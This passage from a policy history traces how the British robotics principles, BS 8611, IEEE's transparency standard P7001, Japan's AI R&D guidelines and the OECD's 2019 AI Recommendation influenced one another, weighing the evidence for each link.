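The committee borrowed this method from industrial safety. The AI Standards Hub lists standards on machine safety and risk management among BS 8611's references. It also lists the international vocabulary for robotics, which supplied definitions that the principles lacked. BS 8611 extends the method to "ethical hazards", which include psychological and social harm. The Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (2016) mentions robot deception, robot addiction and self-learning systems that exceed their remit. The standard treats deception, which the principles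 had condemned when it exploited vulnerable users, as a risk for designers to identify and reduce.

According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), BS 8611 is guidance, and a firm cannot claim to comply with it. The standard also leaves out autonomous systems without a body, such as chatbots. BSI (2023) replaced it with a second edition that updates the guidance on identifying ethical risks.

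The fullest account of the five principles' influence is the University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, an impact case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. The university claims that the principles prompted BSI to form the working group that wrote BS 8611.

Impact case studies are imperfect evidence because a university stands to gain from them and has no reason to look for rival explanations. This one lists 13 corroborating sources, including letters inviting Winfield to brief government. The only source for the claim about the working group is BS 8611 itself, which shows what the committee wrote but not why BSI set up the committee.

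BSI's statements do not settle the matter. BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation* credits roboticists, engineers, safety experts, ethicists and philosophers without mentioning the principles. Dan Palmer of BSI told Digital Trends that the expert committee saw a need for guidelines in an area of "big public debate".

The wording is much better evidence. Clarke (2019), in *Principles for AI*, reproduces the main points of BS 8611 from the Guardian's report. One is "Robots should not be designed solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", which matches the first principle word for word but leaves out the national-security exception that follows, though a journalist may have trimmed it. Another is "Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents", which adds only "the" to the second principle. A third is the plain-language version of the fifth principle with "and its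 behaviour" added at the end. Three matches this close leave little doubt that the committee worked from the British text.

They do not show who brought the phrase "solely or primarily to kill" to BSI. It was already in the draft by Edwards, a lawyer, so if Winfield brought it, the wording was not his own.

Bryson, a second participant, supports the claim about Winfield. She wrote in 2016 that the principles had heavily influenced BS 8611. She had attended two or three of the working group's meetings as an observer, and she gave Winfield, who was a member, much of the credit for keeping the principles in the public mind. Her account is stronger evidence because it is specific, dates from the time, and credits someone at another university. But she had also helped write the principles, and had considered whether they counted as policy "in the cold light of a committee working on REF impact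 cases". Boden and colleagues say that BS 8611 incorporates the principles, but Winfield is one of those colleagues.

This link therefore passes the checks on access, timing and textual trace, but all the testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. BSI might well have produced a guide to robot ethics without the principles, since the risk-assessment method was already available and the public debate was under way, but the guide's general statements would almost certainly have been worded differently.

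### From BSI to Ethically Aligned Design

Winfield then became founding co-chair of the general principles committee in IEEE's global ethics initiative. The University of the West of England says that his work on the EPSRC principles and with BSI led to the invitation. That is plausible, but the university lists no letter from IEEE to support it. Its account also says that by January 2016 Winfield had briefed a G8 committee, attended meetings with the government's chief scientific adviser and discussed AI on a popular BBC radio programme, so IEEE could have found him without BSI.

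The initiative's main publication was *Ethically Aligned Design*, which first appeared in December 2016. In the version of December 2017, the general principles took the form of five concerns, listed in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019):

- infringement of human rights
- measures of prosperity that ignore effects on well-being
- the responsibility and accountability of designers, makers, owners and operators
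- transparency
- misuse

Human rights, responsibility and transparency have counterparts in the British principles. Well-being was new as a principle, and the rule about weapons was no longer on the list. The scope had also widened from robots to all autonomous and intelligent systems.

The meaning of "transparency" changed between the British principles and *Ethically Aligned Design*. In the British text, it meant that people should be able to tell that a robot is a machine. In *Ethically Aligned Design*, according to IEEE (2022), it meant that the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable". A chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot satisfies the British principle but may fail IEEE's if nobody can find out why it gave a particular answer.

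The shared word had a different meaning in each text, so it is weak evidence of influence. As a more specific example, the university says that a page of the 2017 edition uses a paper on ethical governance by Winfield and Marina Jirotka of Oxford. But that paper came out in 2018, so the IEEE authors may have seen a manuscript, or the university may have meant a later edition.

Winfield clearly had access to the IEEE initiative, and so did Bryson, who co-chaired its committee on affective computing from 2016 to 2019. Bryson also presented to the OECD in November 2016 and has since claimed that the OECD's five principles are essentially the British ones. The general principles take up only 19 of roughly 290 pages in the first full edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*.

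### IEEE P7001

The link from *Ethically Aligned Design* to a technical standard on transparency is the best documented in Winfield's standards work. IEEE states in the standard that it set up the working group in direct response to a recommendation in the general principles section of *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE also names Winfield as its chair.

The university's case study says that Winfield led the proposal, drawing on two papers with Jirotka, and that IEEE accepted it in 2017. But IEEE's record shows that it approved the project on 7 December 2016, before either paper appeared. Winfield may already have had the ideas, but the published papers cannot have been the source. A case study has to connect influence to a university's research, which may explain this small mistake.

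P7001, as the project was known during drafting, aimed to make transparency testable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) defines transparency as an honest transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be relevant to the causes of a decision or action and presented in a form meaningful to the recipient.

Because an accident investigator and a patient with a care robot need different information, P7001 has separate scales for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The table shows two of them in the paper's shortened form for robots.

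| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | The robot can explain why it did what it just did | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
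| 4 | The robot can say what it would do in a hypothetical situation | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | No definition | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

An assessor checks whether the feature at each level is present or absent. Winfield and colleagues try this on RoboTED, an imaginary internet-connected teddy bear that talks and recognises faces. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual and an online visual guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes, and it reaches level 2 for the other three groups.

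Both earlier British texts influenced P7001. The paper quotes the fourth principle, and the idea behind it is reflected in level 1 for the public, which requires a system to identify itself as a machine. The ethical risk assessment in BS 8611 helps designers decide how much transparency a product needs. Unlike BS 8611, which offers guidance on robots, P7001 sets requirements and also covers software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems.

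A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, which could mean no more than supplying a manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a claim of compliance misleading on its own, and want assessors to report the level for every group. They also acknowledge that some higher levels require techniques that were still being researched, and that explanations can make people too confident in a system.

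IEEE approved the final version on 8 December 2021 and published it as IEEE 7001-2021 on 4 March 2022. IEEE lists it as an active standard, and anyone can download it for free.

Winfield's influence is easier to accept here than at BSI, because an independent record shows that he led the group. It is less clear how much of the content was his, because the paper has 13 authors, including two of Bryson's former doctoral students at Bath, Andreas Theodorou and Robert Wortham. Transparency was already the most common principle in published AI guidelines, so somebody would probably have tried to standardise it eventually, but the authors knew of no earlier attempt.

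### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) describes how it would work. The box records, with the date and time, what the robot senses, the commands it sends to its motors, the motors' actual positions, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so investigators always have the most recent ones. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

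The proposal fits closely with P7001's scale for accident investigators. Level 3 of that scale requires a log that follows an existing standard, but none existed for robots in general. The 2022 paper proposes a draft standard for social robots, which are designed to interact with people.

The idea also reached the trade unions. UNI Global Union, a federation that the university credits with more than 20 million members, made it the second of its *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The federation wanted the box in AI systems generally, not only robots, and wanted it to hold information about the ethical considerations built into a system and be quick and simple to read.

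The source list in *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, the Spanish edition of UNI Global Union's principles, confirms the university's claim of influence. It includes the British principles, Bryson's commentary on them, IEEE's initiative and a Futurism news item about the black box. This is the best evidence for any of the links because it comes from the document in which UNI adopted the idea. The list does not include Winfield and Jirotka's paper, so UNI may have learned of the black box from a journalist, in which case Winfield did not need a seat on any committee to influence the federation.

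Other parts of UNI's text have a similar origin. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) quotes the IEEE initiative's definition of transparency as being able to discover "how and why the system made a particular decision". UNI's first principle closely paraphrases that definition. Its ninth principle repeats much of the second British principle and cites "Bryson et al 2011" for the rule that a person must have legal responsibility for a robot.

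UNI also hoped that the box would help robots explain themselves to users. Winfield and colleagues favour this use too, although they note that it would break their rule that data should flow only one way, because the robot would have to read its own records. On weapons, UNI rejected the 2010 compromise and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with no exception for national security.

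## 2016 to 2017: Japan takes eight principles to the G7 and the OECD

At the OECD session in November 2016 where Bryson recommended the British principles, Susumu Hirano, a professor of policy studies at Chuo University in Tokyo, presented eight different ones. They were the work of expert groups at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications. The minister had already presented them to the G7.

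### The ministry's study groups

MIC set up its first study group on the future of information technology in February 2015, under Jun Murai of Keio University. The law professor Kozuka, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, counts twelve members from engineering, economics and industry, and no lawyers. The group reported in June.

A larger group first met on 2 February 2016, chaired by Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo, with Murai as adviser. MIC counts 37 members, while Kozuka counts 47. The group included a few lawyers and split into three parts to study economic effects, effects on people and society, and legal questions and risks. According to MIC's 2016 briefing on the group, *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議について*, Sudoh also headed the policy section of the ministry's formal advisory council on information and communications.

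The group studied "AI networking", meaning the linking of AI systems to each other and to other systems over the internet. In an interim report that MIC published two weeks before the G7 meeting, the members addressed the fear that machines that beat people at Go and Japanese chess might one day take their jobs and rule them. They answered that people still design the systems and make the rules, and should therefore agree on some guidelines while the technology was new.

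MIC's one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* listed the resulting eight principles for the G7 ministers. The right-hand column of its table compares them with the eight principles in the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines.

| Japanese principle, 2016 | What it asks for | Nearest principle in the 1980 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | People can explain and verify what the AI network system does | Openness |
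| 2. User assistance | The system helps users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose | Individual participation, loosely |
| 3. Controllability | Humans can control the system | None |
| 4. Security | The system is robust and dependable | Security safeguards |
| 5. Safety | The system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties | None |
| 6. Privacy | The system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties | The subject of the guidelines as a whole |
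| 7. Ethics | Researchers and developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy | None |
| 8. Accountability | Researchers and developers are accountable to users and others with a stake | Accountability |

### The OECD's own model

MIC was open about where the idea came from. On the same page, it called for talks on an international guideline for AI research and development that would refer to the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security. Hirano later told the OECD that the eight principles were modelled on the privacy guidelines.

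The OECD had produced those guidelines while European countries were passing data-protection laws and American companies feared the laws would obstruct the flow of data across borders. In 1978 it gave the problem to a group of government experts chaired by the Australian judge Michael Kirby. The group agreed on eight short principles and wrote an explanatory memorandum, and the OECD Council adopted the guidelines as a non-binding Recommendation in September 1980.

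Soft law of this kind had already influenced Japan. JIPDEC (2020), a Japanese institute for information policy, credits the guidelines with setting the basic direction of Japan's data-protection law. MIC's officials therefore had a domestic example of an expert group's principles ending up in national legislation, and could reasonably hope for the same result with a text that Japan had started.

As the table shows, Japan borrowed the form of the guidelines much more than their content. Both texts contain a short list of named principles without legal force, which governments can adopt first and interpret later. Only transparency, security and accountability have close counterparts, and these ideas are so common that the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing. The matching number of principles is probably a coincidence, since MIC added a ninth a year later.

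The form still mattered because the OECD committee responsible for the privacy guidelines would also consider AI. Its delegates knew how to negotiate this kind of text and had seen the guidelines last for decades.

### What the G7 agreed at Takamatsu

The G7's ministers for information and communications technology met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016, for the first time in 21 years. Two weeks earlier, Nation Thailand's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that the Japanese government wanted international rules with which AI developers "will have to comply". But according to the MIC official Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that the G7 lead international discussions toward guidelines that would be neither regulatory nor binding.

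The ministers adopted a charter, a joint declaration and an annex. In the declaration, the G7 (2016) listed AI, robotics and 5G among emerging technologies. The ministers promised to encourage research on these technologies and to take account of their "broader societal and economic implications". They did not mention principles for AI.

The annex, a catalogue of projects in which one or more members invited the others to take part, comes closer. Its subjects range from smart cities to the digitisation of museum collections. In one entry, Japan, Germany and Italy welcomed collaboration on a study of networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics, which would "discuss and share information on possible principles" for developing networked AI. The entry does not name the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada or the EU, but they adopted the annex as a whole, including opening lines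 that encouraged all members to consider joining the projects.

The G7 accepted that three of its members would study possible principles, but it did not adopt the eight, which MIC had circulated only as "distributed material". MIC was careful about this difference at first. Its *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* used "we agreed" for internet access and data flows, but only "Japan proposed" for a study of networked AI. According to The Japan Times, Takaichi told reporters that her call for further discussion had met with general support.

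At the closing session, recorded in MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), the British minister Ed Vaizey took a question about international rules for AI. He did not mention the five principles that British academics had written, but he called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said that his government would like to help refine Japan's principles.

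Later Japanese accounts describe a broader agreement than the one in the texts the ministers adopted. In November 2016 Hirano told the OECD that the participating countries had agreed to Takaichi's proposal to formulate principles. The preface to MIC's draft guidelines, *国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案* (2017), describes a G7 agreement to keep working towards such guidelines with the OECD's help. Tsuchiya's slides from March 2018 read, "The participating countries agreed to her proposal." The ministers may have agreed to more in conversation than they put on paper.

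The meeting probably mattered more for who attended, including Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, who came as an observer. At the press conference, Takaichi said the G7 should work with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to develop principles for AI.

### Paris, 17 November 2016

Every two years, delegates to the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy choose a subject for a half-day forum with outside speakers. In 2016 they chose AI. The OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), which the speakers reviewed before publication, records that Wyckoff opened by thanking MIC for its support and for encouraging the OECD to look at AI policy.

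Researchers, consultants and companies spoke first, and Yuko Harayama of Japan's Cabinet Office joined by video from Tokyo. Hirano, who had under ten minutes, then opened the session on public policy. He said AI systems would at first work alone, then form networks, then extend people's physical and mental abilities, and finally coexist with humans so closely that people might operate robots by thought. He listed the eight principles and applied them to a driverless car that must choose between protecting its passengers and limiting total casualties.

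Bryson spoke next and went through the five British principles. She also warned against making robots legal persons, since companies could use that status to escape liability and avoid tax. She thought inequality would be a larger problem than unemployment.

Cyrus Hodes represented The Future Society, a think tank then at the Harvard Kennedy School. He focused on the gap between the people who build AI and the people who make policy, and did not offer a list of principles. He urged governments to begin a dialogue in bodies such as the OECD, the EU and the UN. He thought a global race had already begun in which the winners would take most of the gains, and that governments might need to consider a universal income. He also wanted them to bring defence companies together to discuss the ethics of killer robots.

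Two others spoke in the same session. Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University presented more of the Japanese work, including an analysis of what could go wrong when AI systems are networked. Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft presented six principles from the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The delegates heard three lists in all, and each covered transparency, privacy and some form of responsibility or accountability, so no speaker could claim sole credit for those ideas.

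More distinctive wording better shows whom the OECD's staff had listened to. Their summary opens with an overview of what "participants" had said, and several of its phrases came from particular speakers. It defines intelligence partly as doing "the right thing at the right time", which was Bryson's definition, and its statement that AI cannot usefully be a legal person also follows her closely. "Reasonable transparency", the idea that users and experts should work out together how much explanation a system should provide, comes from Kurosaka.

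The most useful evidence for Japan's case is in the passage on guidelines, where the staff wrote that several participants wanted policymakers to convene stakeholders on the "social, economic, ethical, and legal issues of AI networking", and had encouraged the OECD to develop general guidelines. Hardly anyone outside the Japanese ministry's circle used the term "AI networking", and the whole quoted phrase matches the summary of Hirano's talk. The staff presented Japan's request as the view of several participants, although at least some of them were probably Japanese.

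### Two accounts of the next steps

Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy division, closed the forum by outlining how the OECD might arrive at a Recommendation. Less than a month later, Hirano (2016) gave his account of her remarks to MIC's sub-group for the principles in *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*. The sub-group was part of the ministry's third expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, which had 34 members and four advisers.

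| | OECD's summary, 10 February 2017 | Hirano's report, 13 December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Material to build on | Work in "some countries like Japan, the United States or the United Kingdom", and private or research initiatives | Japan's proposal for international guidelines on AI development |
| Steps in 2017 | Analysis by the OECD, then a discussion with stakeholders in September | A symposium in September or October with Japan as co-host, then talks in the committee in November |
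| Step in 2018 | Guidance or a draft Council Recommendation, if the committee's members agreed | Start of the process towards a Recommendation, if countries responded well |

The accounts agree on the order of events and on the need for member countries' approval, but they differ over whose work was the starting point. Each writer had a reason to favour his or her version. Hirano was reporting to the people who had written the principles. He told them that people had to stand because the room was so full, that Wyckoff had seemed to praise Japan, and that most of the audience appeared to favour the eight principles, especially transparency, ethics and controllability. The OECD's officials serve all the member states, and labelling a future Recommendation Japanese before negotiations had begun would hardly have helped it.

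Hirano's version is earlier and includes details that the OECD left out. For example, he knew that Japan would co-host the symposium, which it did. But the OECD's version fits better with the rest of the forum, where speakers had discussed work from several countries and companies. Most likely, Carblanc mentioned Japan first or most prominently, and Hirano focused on the part about Japan.

The footnote to the passage cites a House of Commons committee's report on robotics and AI, not the five principles, so the reference to the United Kingdom does not show that Bryson had persuaded anyone.

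### Turin and the joint conference

By January 2017, MIC had planned how it would take the principles to the G7 and the OECD. Its paper on the public consultation, *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017), includes a timeline that runs from Takamatsu through the Paris forum to a symposium in Tokyo, the next G7 meetings in Italy and an event with the OECD. In MIC's *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration*, which Japan wrote as the outgoing G7 presidency, the ministry recommended the topic to the Italians and announced that it would "take the initiative" on principles in collaboration with bodies such as the OECD.

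The Tokyo symposium took place on 13 and 14 March. According to MIC, participants from Japan, the United States and Europe favoured soft law. In May the Japanese cabinet endorsed further discussion in the G7 and the OECD. On 28 July the ministry's experts published their *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. They kept the eight principles with some rewording and added a new one, collaboration, at the top of the list. Under this principle, developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with other systems.

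Kozuka finds that the drafters carefully avoided saying who is liable when an AI system does harm, and said nothing about enforcement. They asked developers to explain their systems, but this emphasis could suggest that a developer who has explained the risks owes nothing more, leaving the user to bear the cost of an accident. The British principles had at least required that somebody be legally responsible for a robot.

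The G7's ministers for technology and industry met in Turin in September 2017. In an annex on "human centric AI", the G7 (2017) credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate and cited Japan's guidelines as an example of the exchanges that had followed. The ministers adopted no principles, but they listed accountability, transparency, privacy, cybersecurity and safety among the topics under discussion, alongside growth and jobs. They dropped the word "networked", on which the Japanese had based their scheme, and looked forward to more dialogue with the OECD's support.

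The Turin annex also shows how wording moves between international bodies. The ministers wrote that AI might help with "complex global challenges" such as the environment, transport and health, because it could pick out "complex cause and effect relationships". The OECD's staff had used both phrases, with the same three examples, seven months earlier in their summary of the Paris forum. The second phrase goes back to Lynette Webb, a policy manager at Google, who had told the forum that AI could help scientists understand "hugely complex cause and effect relationships". There is no sign that Webb or anyone else campaigned for the sentence. Most likely, someone drafting for the G7 had the OECD's summary to hand and reused its wording.

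A month later, on 26 and 27 October, the OECD and MIC held their joint conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", in Paris. Two members of the Japanese group presented the draft guidelines. MIC reported that experts from government, business and universities discussed the opportunities and problems AI would bring, the role of policy, and how countries should work together. The participants did not adopt a text there either. After eighteen months, Japan had no international agreement on its principles, but it had kept the subject on the agendas of the G7 and the OECD and had made a Recommendation the obvious next step for the OECD.

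### A ministry's project or its advisers'?

Kozuka describes Japan as usually reactive and selective when others try to harmonise laws, and finds it "exceptional" that the country took the lead on AI.

MIC's stated reason, in the preface to the draft guidelines, was that a country with an ageing population could solve its own problems with AI and share what it learned. Kozuka suggests a more commercial reason. If something goes wrong, a developer that followed official guidelines can use them as a "safe harbour", meaning evidence that it did not act in bad faith. Since companies sell AI across borders, this protection is much more useful if other countries recognise it.

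CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), by Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University, treats both reasons as part of a wider strategy of "international interoperability". Japan cannot set standards through the size of its AI industry, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation, as the EU does, so it seeks agreement on a few core principles that everyone's rules can share. It works through the G7 and the OECD because it is a full member of both. Ichikawa concludes that the government has cared more about interoperability than about reducing the risks of AI at home, where the public has worried about them less than people in the West have. The Japanese government helped to fund the study, but it is unlikely to have wanted this conclusion.

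MIC continued the strategy after the advisers' first efforts. It lent the OECD an official, Nobuhisa Nishigata, who worked on the Recommendation, and by 2021 another MIC official was chairing the OECD's digital economy committee (JIPDEC, 2021).

MIC also faced competition within the Japanese government from the Cabinet Office, which had its own AI advisory board and its own vision of the future, "Society 5.0", which the whole cabinet had adopted. In spring 2018 the Cabinet Office set up a group to write principles for a "human-centred AI society", with MIC's guidelines as material for discussion. Kozuka treats this as a conflict over jurisdiction. International recognition would presumably have strengthened MIC's position, although no official is on record as saying so.

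All this makes the eight principles look like a ministry's project. MIC's research institute ran the study groups, Wyckoff thanked the ministry in Paris, and MIC officials shaped the text. MIC's *「ＡＩ開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けた国際的議論の用に供する素案の作成に関する論点整理* (2016) proposes definitions and an order for the principles, and already contains the ninth principle, collaboration, under a provisional name. The officials may have been writing up a member's suggestion, but the experts were at least working from the officials' outline.

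The best argument for the advisers is that officials drafting alone would probably have produced narrower guidelines. Kozuka argues that because MIC chose an informal group over one of its statutory councils, the members could look beyond the ministry's jurisdiction and start from a picture of a good society instead of a compromise between interests. He attributes the guidelines' strong commitments to democracy, academic freedom and free expression partly to that leeway.

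It is harder to make the case for any one adviser. Sudoh chaired the group that was at work when the eight principles appeared, but it had dozens of members, and we can't tell from his role as chair which ideas were his. Someone who reads Japanese might be able to find out from the groups' minutes, which are on MIC's website. Hirano had access to the OECD at the right moment and left a trace in its summary, but he was there to present the ministry's proposal, and Kurosaka could have presented it in his place.

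The University of Tokyo's *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* credits the Takamatsu proposal with having "catalyzed international attention" to AI governance, but the White House began a series of public workshops on AI in May 2016, too soon after the proposal to have been prompted by it, and published its own report that October. Even without Japan, the OECD would very likely have taken up AI within a year or two, though it might have spent longer on analysis before anyone proposed that it write principles.

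## 2018 to 2019: The OECD expert group and the G20

In May 2018, eighteen months after the Paris forum, the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form a group of experts on AI. The group was to "scope" principles that would foster trust in AI and encourage people to adopt it, so that the committee could draft a Council Recommendation during 2019. Hirano had told MIC's experts in 2016 to expect this process to start in 2018.

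### Four meetings and a redraft

The experts met four times in under five months. They first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report by TUAC, the OECD's trade union advisory committee. They returned to Paris in November. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate* lists the third meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 15 to 17 January 2019, and its *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting* lists the fourth at the World Government Summit in Dubai from 7 to 9 February.

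The experts finished their proposals in Dubai and handed them to the committee of government delegates. The committee wrote a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March, less than five weeks after Dubai. Ministers adopted it in the OECD Council on 22 May. Japan's delegation to the OECD, in *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted (22 May 2019)* (2019), lists the 42 governments that signed up: the OECD's 36 member states at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

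Accounts differ in how much credit they give the experts. In its original background note, the OECD wrote that the committee had developed the draft by "drawing on" the experts' final document. Five years later, in a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) wrote that the experts had led the work. Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a conference report, attributes the Recommendation to the expert group, although only the Council can issue one. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) is more careful, although two of the Harvard centre's staff were in the group. It says the experts made proposals, which the OECD then reviewed and developed.

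Wonki Min, a vice-minister in South Korea's science ministry, chaired both the expert group and the committee that rewrote its work, which made the handover less of a break. He was well placed to warn the experts about what governments would refuse. An official told Natorski anonymously that the South Korean chair guided the talks towards a text the United States could accept. If that is right, Min could have started doing so before the delegates had a text to negotiate.

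### Who was in the group

The OECD's membership list has 55 names, which fall into seven categories.

| Route into the group | Members | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | 31 | Nominees of 20 OECD members and of Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| European Commission | 2 | Officials |
| Business committee | 4 | Including IBM and Microsoft |
| Trade union committee | 2 | One from TUAC, one from UNI Global Union |
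| Civil society committee | 2 | Including the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Internet technical committee | 1 | The managing director of IEEE |
| Invited experts | 13 | Including staff of Harvard, MIT, DeepMind, OpenAI and UNESCO |

Most members of the expert group worked for governments. Of the 31 national nominees, six came from universities or research institutes, and the other 25 were officials, regulators or advisers to ministers. Some of these 25, such as the two Americans from the State and Commerce departments, held the kind of job that delegates normally come from. A government could therefore object to a sentence twice, first through its nominee and then through its delegate.

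But 16 of the 36 member states, including Italy and Spain, had no nominee on the list. Their first formal chance to change the text came in the committee, when a draft already existed and the ministers' meeting was two months away.

The OECD also thanks 17 people who contributed without being members. Neither Bryson nor Winfield is among them or among the 55 members. The OECD's staff chose the invited experts and had heard Bryson speak in 2016, so they could have invited her, though she may have been unavailable. Either of them could still have contributed through a private conversation or an email, but anyone who credits them with the OECD's wording has to show how their ideas reached the group.

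### The experts' wording and the delegates' wording

The experts' clearest contribution is the definitions. One subgroup worked on what AI is, led by Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher. Another worked on the lifecycle of an AI system, led by Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA, France's computing research institute. In the abstract of the experts' report, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, the OECD highlights both pieces of work and states that they informed the Recommendation.

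The 2019 text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. It divides the system's lifecycle into four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. Because the lifecycle includes operation, a hospital that operates a diagnostic system is an "AI actor" just as much as the company that built it, and shares the duties set out in the principles. Legislators later borrowed the definition of an AI system, which has influenced law more than any of the five principles.

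The origin of the principles themselves is harder to trace. The best early evidence is *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides that two OECD officials showed to members of parliament on 10 October 2018, about two weeks after the experts' first meeting. The slides list three planned tiers of principles: general ones, operational ones about design and development, and ones for government policy. TUAC's report on the first meeting describes the same three tiers. The adopted text has only two, because someone merged the operational tier into the general principles.

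The October slides already contained nearly all the ideas in the five headings of the 2019 principles, either as examples of principles or in a list of policy issues. Only sustainable development and robustness were missing.

In the slides, transparency also partly means knowing which factors influence a result and being able to challenge it. Under the adopted principle, people harmed by an outcome should be able to challenge it using plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind it. The idea that the staff presented in October therefore remained after at least two more meetings of experts and a committee's redraft. Perset and Nishigata may have been summarising what the experts had told them, but the idea probably also has an older legal source. The EU's data-protection regulation, which had applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic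 involved" in some automated decisions, and the OECD's principle also requires "meaningful information".

The first principle most likely came from inside the OECD rather than from AI ethicists. Inclusive growth and well-being are standard OECD aims, and the slides present its existing digital policy programme, Going Digital, as a route to "growth and well-being".

The committee's work is most visible in the legal frame. The experts could propose principles, but delegates had to decide what governments were recommending, what they were asking of companies and who would monitor progress. The preamble cites eight earlier OECD instruments, including the privacy guidelines on which Japan had modelled its list. It does not name the British, Japanese or any other earlier AI principles, and mentions only "important work" in other forums.

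Delegates may also have added the qualifications. Four of the five principles contain some version of the phrase "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art". The repetition suggests that people went through a finished draft to limit what each duty required. But the business nominees in the expert group had the same motive, so the phrase may predate the committee's redraft.

### The people who brought earlier texts

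Japan's two nominees were Osamu Sudoh, who had chaired the study group behind the eight principles, and Susumu Hirano, who had presented them in Paris. The OECD also thanks Kentaro Kotsuki, from MIC's research institute, for contributing. Nishigata was on the OECD's staff as well, so the eight principles had more people close to the drafting than any other earlier text.

Konstantinos Karachalios, IEEE's managing director, held the internet technical community's only seat on the OECD expert group. A colleague contributed alongside the members, and Ali Hessami, who chaired the working group for an IEEE standard on ethics in system design, helped a subgroup. IEEE had released the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* less than a year before the group first met, so Karachalios had a recent text to promote.

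Christina Colclough represented UNI Global Union, whose ten principles of 2017 drew on the five British principles and on the ethical black box. The unions got part of what they wanted. The Recommendation includes "internationally recognised labour rights" among the values that AI actors should respect, and it states that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, "including in the workplace". It also calls on governments to ensure a "fair transition" for workers, partly through social dialogue (talks between employers, unions and the state).

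TUAC had also asked for a larger role for collective bargaining, money for workers' transitions, compulsory validation when developers test AI, and a rule that nobody should "humanise" robots. The Recommendation calls for support for displaced workers but omits the other three requests. It also doesn't mention a black box. It calls for traceability of data, processes and decisions, which requires keeping records but doesn't specify a device for recording them.

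Colclough cannot take sole credit for the labour wording, which had other possible sources. A colleague from TUAC also sat on the expert group, Germany had nominated an official from its labour ministry, and the preamble cites a 2016 statement by the OECD's labour ministers.

Cyrus Hodes spoke for a think tank at the 2016 forum. By 2018 he was advising the UAE's minister for AI, and he sat in the expert group as the UAE government's nominee. The UAE's AI ministry also hosted the Dubai meeting. But Hodes had not proposed a list of principles in 2016, so he left no wording to trace into the OECD principles, and the UAE was not among the 42 governments that signed up to them in May.

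### Nishigata and Perset

Of the people in this history, Nobuhisa Nishigata comes closest to being Stone's transfer agent. The OECD's short biography, *Nobuhisa Nishigata*, describes him as a Japanese telecommunications official who worked at the OECD from 2017 to 2021 as an economist and policy analyst on AI, then returned to MIC. In *Greetings from Hosting Government*, Nishigata says he took part in both scoping and developing the principles. So he worked on the text both before and after the experts passed it to the delegates, which few of the academics can have done.

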